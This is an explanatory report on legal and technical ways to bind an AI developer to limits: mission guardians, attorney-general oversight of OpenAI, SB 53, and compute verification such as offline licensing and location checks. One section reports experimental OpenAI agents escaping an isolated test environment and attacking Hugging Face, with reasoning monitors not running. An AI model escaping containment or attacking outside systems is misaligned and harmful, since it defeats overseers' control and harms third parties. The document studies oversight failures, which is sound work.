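No trustee has yet tested Anthropic's arrangement by defying the company's managers. OpenAI's board, which had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have, tried something similar in 2023.

In November 2023, OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The non-profit's directors owed their duty to its mission, and investors, including Microsoft, could not vote them out. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and giving no example in public.

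Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

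OpenAI's board had every legal right it needed and still lost, because the company's value lay in employees who could leave. A court order would not have helped, since no court will force several hundred engineers to keep working for a board they reject. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has since accepted new duties and powers in an agreement with California's attorney general.

### Ben & Jerry's

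When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement put an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission and gave Unilever control of finances and operations. Unilever could appoint only a minority of the directors, and the independent members chose their own successors.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, because doing so was "inconsistent with our values". It said it would also end its arrangement with the Israeli company that made and sold its products there. Several US states with laws against boycotts of Israel sold pension-fund investments in Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's.

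Unilever bypassed the board in June 2022 by selling the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the same Israeli manufacturer, which could keep selling in both Israel and the West Bank under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever argued that it could decide on the sale itself because it was an operational matter. The independent directors sued in Ben & Jerry's name. In August a federal judge in New York refused to block the sale because the directors had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December.

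Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of stopping the company from speaking out about Gaza. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as a separate listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent. Magnum soon limited service on Ben & Jerry's independent board to nine years, so the chair, Anuradha Mittal, could not stay. An independent board's power to choose its own successors gives little protection if the parent can change the rules on who qualifies.

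### Whether investors should be able to override a guardian

In a 2026 paper on Ben & Jerry's, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter claim that the bodies meant to protect the missions of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed those missions. They defend giving investors the power to override such bodies.

Critics of these guardians have some evidence on their side. Ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's lost control of its brand in Israel. At OpenAI, the attempt to remove Altman left him stronger, and the board lost the directors who had been most willing to confront him. A guardian that has nothing to lose financially can also act rashly or pursue its own politics, and nobody can vote it out. Investors may refuse to fund a company with such a guardian unless they can undo its worst mistakes.

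The argument applies better to OpenAI than to Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's directors made their own mistake by failing to explain a drastic step to the people whose support they needed. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardian made a decision within its stated field, and the damage came mainly from the parent's response. If a guardian harms its mission whenever it resists a stronger opponent and loses, its safest course would be never to resist.

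Critics of investor overrides think that a guardian whom investors can remove cannot enforce a restriction that is expensive for the company. The company will keep to a limit that costs it nothing, so a guardian is needed when breaking the limit would be worth billions, which is also when investors have the most reason to use their override. They may not even have to use it, since trustees who know they can lose their powers may give way quietly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that this kind of failsafe could leave the trustees with little real authority.

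A guardian's power to enforce a restriction depends on how many votes it takes to remove the guardian. If holders of 51% of the shares can do so at once, the guardian is little more than an adviser. Requiring a high supermajority gives much stronger protection, especially if the people who must agree do not all profit from the breach. Anthropic's override probably falls somewhere in between. The founders set up the trust and say they believe in its purpose, but they also run the company it supervises, and a restriction is most likely to come under pressure when the founders themselves want to break it.

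The critics have the better case on use restrictions in particular. Fried and Reiter worry about guardians with wide discretion, who can turn a vague mission into an expensive decision that nobody agreed to. A guardian whose only job is to refuse training runs above 10^26 operations has little room to do this, and investors can see the cost before they invest.

### A special share for the foundation

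The foundation could therefore combine the structure of Anthropic's trust with consent rights like those in the U.S. Steel golden share. A purpose trust would hold one special share in the developer, and the developer's charter would require the trust's consent for any training run above 10^26 operations, any non-medical use of the patient records and any use in weapons. Under Delaware law, a class of stock normally gets its own vote on a charter amendment that would take away its special rights, so the other stockholders could not remove these requirements without the trust's approval.

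Delaware courts have let companies eliminate special stock through a merger when the charter protected it only against amendments, so the charter should protect it against mergers too. The charter should also cover subsidiaries, or the developer could set one up to carry out a prohibited training run. The foundation would still need the lease, because a buyer of the chips would have no obligations to the trust.

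The trust document should name the patients' charity as an enforcer, with a right to see the trustees' decisions and money to sue them if they give consent carelessly. One director chosen by the trust would help detect violations, since directors can demand internal records that an outside stockholder would struggle to get. One director out of seven could not fire the chief executive or set the company's strategy, which should make investors more willing to accept the arrangement. If investors still insisted on an override, the foundation could ask for a long notice period, such as two years, so that the developer could not use the override for a run meant to beat a rival next month.

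## Supervision by attorneys general, and who else can sue

With a special share, the foundation relies on the trustees to enforce the conditions, and on the patients' charity to act if the trustees don't. If neither did, the attorney general of the relevant US state might still be able to step in, provided the arrangement counted as charitable.

### Why attorneys general supervise charities

When a donor leaves money to a hospital for treating the poor, no particular patient has a right to it, so if the hospital spends it on a car park, nobody has lost anything a court would recognise. English courts therefore let the Crown's lawyer, the Attorney General, sue on the public's behalf, and American states gave their own attorneys general the same power. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the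 representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Donors usually cannot sue, because a gift no longer belongs to them. In Connecticut, the Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in medical subjects, and the university later closed its nursing school. The foundation complained that its money had gone into the university's general funds, but in 1997 the state's supreme court ruled that it had no standing. Other members of the public have even less chance, as the neighbours in Taylor found. One practical reason for keeping them out is that a charity anyone could sue might spend much of its donations on lawyers.

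States have made some exceptions that let people other than the attorney general sue. The Uniform Trust Code lets whoever set up a charitable trust sue to enforce it. In California, a charity's own directors and officers can sue, as can people with a contractual or property interest in the assets and anyone the attorney general authorises. A donor who wants to keep some control should therefore make sure the gift agreement gives them the right to enforce it.

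Attorneys general have many other duties, and few of their staff work on charities. A 2016 study by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 350 full-time staff in state charity offices nationwide. OpenAI got far more attention than most charities do, so it is a good test of how well such supervision can work.

### What OpenAI agreed with California

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both states' attorneys general could object when it planned to restructure. The first plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Under pressure from the two officials, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization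 Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

The concessions are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, 2025, the day before the restructuring took effect. The 28-clause memorandum is between the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Its legal basis is a state law that makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

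The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through Class N stock, a special share class that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors (clause 2). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself (clause 7). The Foundation keeps these powers only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board may decide to give the stock up.

**Clause 8** requires the company's charter to make its directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. The rule limits the directors' reasons but not what they decide. They would break it by releasing a dangerous model because a delay would cost billions, but not by releasing the same model because they sincerely thought it would benefit humanity. The attorney general would probably need emails or minutes to tell which reason they had.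 The clause doesn't define "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reports that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

**Clauses 9 and 11** concern the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024, the month its Superalignment team broke up. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the board, and Sam Altman was a member. He left that September, when the board expanded the committee's powers. The memorandum makes it a committee of the Foundation and requires a separate contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general but does not have to publish it.

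The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The attorney general can insist that the committee keep this authority, but probably can't make the committee use it. Clause 11 explicitly mentions halting only releases, but the committee also oversees model development, so it may be able to stop a training run too.

Under Clause 18, senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also supply "timely information about its operations". The clause provides no right to inspect computers or question engineers, and it doesn't require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee to attend the meetings.

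**Clause 19** requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
- a material reduction in the Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The three weeks' notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. A material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority also requires advance notice, but clause 11 does not set a number of days.

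Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the changes listed in clause 19. The 21 days don't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, which should discourage vague notices. The clause doesn't cover experts for any other work, so California would have to pay for an engineer to find out why a safety test went wrong.

Clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. This favours the public, because outsiders would learn much less from private arbitration, which companies often prefer.

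The memorandum has no expiry date, and under Clause 27 it can end only if both parties agree in writing. But they can release each other without asking anyone else, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their AGI clause. A Pennsylvania trust and the state's attorney general did something similar. In 2002, after complaints from alumni of the Milton Hershey School, the trust that funds the school agreed with the attorney general to reform how the trust was run. They loosened the agreement the following year. The alumni association sued to restore the original terms, but in 2006 the state's supreme court held that it had no standing.

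California's attorney general can serve only two four-year terms, so a 25-year restriction would probably outlast at least three attorneys general. Any successor could treat the memorandum as a low priority or bargain it away.

Under clause 28, Attorney General Bonta relies "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI told his office, and reserves all the office's rights. If OpenAI misled the state, he could argue that his promise not to object to the restructuring no longer holds (clause 22). But he would first have to find out, and each new investor would make the restructuring harder to unwind.

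### Delaware's conditions

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a separate Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025. Its conditions closely match California's. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, the committee can halt releases, and the state gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Jennings also hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal's finances.

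The two sets of conditions are stronger together, because California and OpenAI could agree to end the memorandum without releasing OpenAI from its commitments to Delaware. Jennings said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's and would sue if necessary. She also expected a safety expert to join the nonprofit's side of the governance and report any problems immediately.

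### The committee's record

The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the spring of 2026, during a trial over OpenAI's nonprofit status, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence than anything available for Anthropic's trust, although *Not For Private Gain* points out that nobody has said which models were involved or what worried the committee.

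The committee may have been much less effective in the summer of 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI models that were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, in an incident involving about 700 software agents. OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. There had been earlier signs. On June 27, OpenAI's own responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

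It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these signs, and it could hardly have acted on them without being told. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the Foundation on overseeing the company.

That still seems to be the case in December 2026. CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion* reports that in March the Foundation hired a finance chief and a head of life sciences, and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba joined to lead its work on AI safety. Zaremba's appointment was part of a plan for spending on charitable projects, so it does not seem to answer the critics. Neither the Foundation nor OpenAI appears to have announced staff for the committee itself.

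OpenAI has fixed another gap that the critics listed. The agreements with both states required a second director, besides Kolter, to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's by late October 2026. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

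Christiano is an unusually independent choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI. His expertise makes the committee better able to ask the right questions, but he still needs people who can find the answers.

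### California's 2026 lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents were probably much less serious than the Hugging Face attack.

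California's suit against OpenAI makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the return of any profits from that conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

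Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum or misuse of charitable assets. California could have brought almost the same case against a company with no nonprofit behind it. The memorandum allows such claims because clause 23 preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

Bonta's reasons for choosing these claims are not public, but the memorandum would have been a difficult basis for the suit. It sets no standard for testing unreleased models and no penalty for breaking its promises. To use clause 8, the state would have had to prove that directors put money ahead of the mission, but the problem may have been that engineers missed warnings the directors never saw. California's consumer and nuisance laws let the state base its case on what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

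The complaint also shows that the promised access to information had helped little. Bonta's office had a right to quarterly meetings and timely information, yet it resorted to subpoenas (formal demands for evidence). According to the state, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. A lawsuit gives the office stronger tools, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents during discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence.

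OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. He also denied stonewalling, and said OpenAI had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe (Detrow and Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

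Pusateri fairly points out that other laboratories have had similar incidents, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to be careful about what it hands over. But OpenAI's published reports cannot show whether it answered the state's questions. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Suing also puts Bonta in an awkward position, since he supervises the Foundation's charitable assets and is now asking a court to penalise it. But the penalties are unlikely to hurt the Foundation's charitable work much, because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain.

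California benefits financially from OpenAI's success. The memorandum requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties, and its opening paragraphs praise the company's jobs and tax revenue. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, with about half of the investment linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. An attorney general might hesitate to enforce a restriction that could drive such a company away. Bonta still sued, which is some evidence that an attorney general can resist that pressure.

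A coalition of 15 states has also sought answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. Having several possible enforcers makes it less likely that all will lose interest, although none of these other officials is a party to the memorandum.

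### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "stolen a charity" by building a for-profit business. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he asked the court to make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

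OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had come with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm. They said he had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued to the jury that if OpenAI won, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money.

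On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. The court did not rule on the merits of either the charitable-trust claim or the unjust-enrichment claim (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The charitable-trust claim had a three-year limit. Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, after dropping an earlier one in a state court, so he could not recover for harm he had known about before August 2021. The jury found that he had known about the behaviour by then. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and changed it in several steps afterwards, which made it hard to say when the alleged breach happened, and Musk insisted that its timing was the only question.

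A donor enforcing a 25-year restriction could easily sue too late. If a developer weakens a condition gradually, each change may seem too small to justify a lawsuit, and the deadline for challenging the first one may pass before the donor notices how much has changed. California gives its attorney general much longer, ten years, to sue over charitable assets. The donor could also require annual reports in its contract, so that each false report would be a new breach with its own deadline.

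Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the jury's finding was about facts and had substantial evidence behind it. There appears to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December 2026, and it is unclear how far Musk has taken it. The appeal that IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes as reaching the Ninth Circuit in the summer is from xAI's separate case about data-centre trade secrets.

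### What everyone else can do

People who haven't made a gift have mostly had to rely on writing letters to attorneys general. In 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status. Its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* repeated the request with evidence from Musk's suit. Bonta's office did investigate, so such letters may help, but Public Citizen had no way to compel it. The public also has little power over Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked him to revisit it before OpenAI sells shares to the public, but he is free to decline.

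Attorneys general can also resist being made to take sides. Musk named California's attorney general, Bonta, as a party to his lawsuit against OpenAI. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked the judge to remove him, arguing in part that the US Constitution limits suits against states in federal court.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have nonetheless sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking a pause in AI development. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, they filed a few days before California sued OpenAI. The companies are likely to challenge the nonprofits' standing. The nonprofits may have a better chance if they can show that a particular incident harmed them, because a general fear of AI would barely distinguish them from the rest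 of the public.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, deals with AI promises more directly than charity law does and applies whether or not a developer has a nonprofit. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is the same number as the foundation's limit, but the law allows training above it and only imposes duties on developers that do so.

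The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If a developer does not follow its framework, the attorney general, and no one else, can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and it protects some employees who report dangers.

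SB 53 therefore solves the main legal problem with a pledge, which is that nobody has a clear right to enforce it. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute had this problem. If a large developer put a similar promise in its framework today, breaking it could lead to a penalty, at least if the promise concerned catastrophic risk.

But the developer writes the promise. OpenAI already had a detailed Preparedness Framework, which it had last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version of the old one. Among the differences it lists are these:

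| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

According to Not For Private Gain, breaking the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. OpenAI could argue that the older, stricter framework is now only a voluntary policy. The gap for internal models matters most, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. This may be part of why California sued under other laws.

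Penalizing a company for breaking its promises gives its lawyers a reason to promise less. Without SB 53, though, the stricter framework would have been just as voluntary, and the public would have had nothing enforceable. The law also makes a retreat more visible, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That is more than Google had to do when it dropped its list of banned AI applications. A legislature could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum commitments itself, but it would then have to choose them and keep them up to date.

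The foundation could use SB 53 alongside its contract. The developer would agree to put the 10^26 limit in its published framework and not to remove it without consent from the patients' charity. If the developer broke the limit, the charity could sue for breach of contract and the attorney general could seek a penalty. SB 53 would be less useful for the condition on patient records, because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks and misuse of a dataset would rarely count as one. The foundation could also make its purpose trust charitable, so that the attorney general could act if the trustees neglected the conditions. The charity would still need its own right to sue, because the attorney general might be too busy with other cases to act.

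## How compliance with limits on compute, data and model use can be measured

The patients' charity could gather much better evidence on some of the foundation's three conditions than on others. Outsiders can often estimate how much computing a cluster has done to within a factor of about two. Showing which data trained a model is much harder, and outsiders may learn nothing about what people do with a model they have downloaded.

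### Counting operations

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the most operations a chip can carry out per second, and utilisation is the average share of that rate it achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, so the foundation's 20,000 chips peak at about 2 × 10^19 a second, or 1.7 × 10^24 a day. The developer would therefore need at least 58 days to reach 10^26 operations.

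Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names two bottlenecks, how fast a chip can access its memory and how fast the links between chips are. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it reported about 400 trillion operations a second per H100, roughly 40% of the peak. The table shows how long the foundation's cluster would take to reach the limit.

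| Utilisation | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 58 |
| 50% | 116 |
| 35% | 165 |
| 25% | 231 |

Suppose the charity knows only that all 20,000 chips worked on one model for 100 days. The run would have passed the 10^26 limit only if utilisation was above 58%, so the developer probably complied, but the charity could not be certain. If the run had lasted 231 days, a breach would be very likely.

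The charity can separately estimate the compute used from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reported those figures but its cluster had performed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, by working on the model for 300 days at 35% utilization, the charity could ask what the other two-thirds were for. Failed attempts and small experiments might legitimately explain the difference, so the condition should say whether they count.

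A compute limit should also name a number format. The H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on numbers stored in 16 bits. In an 8-bit format, which some developers now use for training, it is about twice as fast, and 20,000 of them running at full speed could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. US export rules account for this difference with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 16,000 in either format.

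### What chip counts and power records miss

Electricity use provides another check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server, network and cooling. The cluster would therefore draw about 28 megawatts, and a run of 10^26 operations would use at least about 39 gigawatt-hours. If the site used only 10 gigawatt-hours in a year, the developer could not have completed such a run there on H100s. This test requires knowing the type of chip, because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. Some governments are starting to collect these figures. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

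High power use proves much less, because the chips may have been doing something else, such as running a finished model for customers (inference), which uses the same chips as training. Training tends to keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls over the day. But many developers now train a model partly by having it write huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, so a single project can involve a lot of inference. The condition has to specify whether those operations count too.

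Idle chips can also mislead a verifier. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs whose owners had left a monitoring tool open to the internet. Nearly 60% were idle when Lava checked. Lava warned that this snapshot did not represent the industry, but a verifier who assumed 35% utilisation around the clock could still wrongly accuse a developer.

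The more serious problem is chips that the verifier does not know about. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American efforts to stop them. That is over 20 times the number in the foundation's cluster. The foundation's developer could lawfully rent extra chips from a cloud provider. Renting leaves invoices, so the charity's audit right should cover the developer's cloud accounts as well as its own data centre.

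A developer could also split a run, for instance by doing 9 × 10^25 operations on the foundation's chips and finishing on rented ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four known ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a smaller model, and letting the finished model do much more computing each time someone uses it. The foundation can deal with the first three by counting all the operations that went into a model, including those that produced any earlier model it builds on. No rule about training covers the fourth. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model does more computing when it answers.

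Published models can reveal some facts about their training, such as the type of GPU used. Training starts from random numbers that a computer generates by a fixed procedure, and these numbers depend partly on the type of GPU. Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that the American researcher Will Depue found traces of these starting values in finished models. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Depue reproduced 445 rows of starting values exactly on an Nvidia B300 but not on an H100. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

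If the foundation's developer published a model with traces of a chip type that the foundation had never paid for, the charity would have good reason to ask about other clusters. But the trace identifies only the type of chip that generated the starting values, not how many operations followed, and a developer that knows about the test could generate those values on a different machine.

### Offline licensing

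Researchers have proposed building some of the checks into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs, based on a 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers. One is offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it has a valid permit.

For the foundation, an offline permit could be a short file that names one chip and the amount of work it may do, which the issuer signs with a secret cryptographic key. The chip would check the signature, then count its own operations and stop when it had used up the allowance. It would need a counter that nobody can turn back, or the owner could use the same permit twice. The permit is "offline" because the chip does not need an internet connection, since someone can deliver the file by any route.

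The limit of 10^26 operations, spread over 20,000 chips, comes to 5 × 10^21 per chip, or 58 days of work at peak speed. If the issuer gave each chip a permit of that size, the cluster could not exceed the limit without a renewal. However, ten small training runs that the contract allows would also use up the permits, so the issuer would still have to find out what the chips had been doing before renewing them. Permits would still help because the developer would have to provide that evidence to keep working, whereas now it can ignore the charity's questions until a court orders it to answer.

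### Location checks

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that people can fake GPS signals, and that the signals often do not get through the walls of a data centre. Alternatively, a server at a known location, called a landmark, can send the chip a request and measure how long the signed reply takes.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply to a message from a landmark arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. The real distance is usually much shorter, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method depends on the chip keeping its signing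 key secret, because anyone who extracted the key could use an ordinary computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place.

Location checks on AI chips are cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The main gap is the period before the chips are switched on. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors can visit instead, but BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that smugglers can pass an inspection by showing non-working replica servers and keeping the real ones elsewhere.

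A location check would help the foundation if the developer secretly moved the chips or sold them abroad, but it would not reveal the size of a training run or any weapons work in the original building.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can inspect all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

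The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. The statement would not reveal the exact number, the data or the model's design. The processors could also certify that no model above a threshold had ever trained on a particular set of chips. That is almost exactly what the foundation wants to know, though it would still need to ask about other chips.

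A guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run once it passes 10^26 operations. The parties would decide in advance who could change the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments. The chip might stop working unless it installed an update every three months. For a 25-year condition, the foundation could require that both it and the charity approve any change.

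Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their system is feasible, but say early versions might have to be less secure and support only simpler rules. They designed the system for agreements between rival states, so it has to withstand attacks by governments. The foundation could probably accept a weaker enclosure, since its developer has less money than a government and more to lose from a lawsuit.

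### What is on the market

Only part of this is available in December 2026.

| Check | What it can establish | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs |
| Confidential computing | Which software a chip loaded, without exposing the data | Available on Nvidia's H100 and B200 |
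| Offline licensing | Chip has not exceeded a set amount of work | Proposed |
| Guarantee processor | Claims about whole training runs | Proposed |

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software to help customers monitor their chips. It uses server data and message travel times to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers who don't comply.

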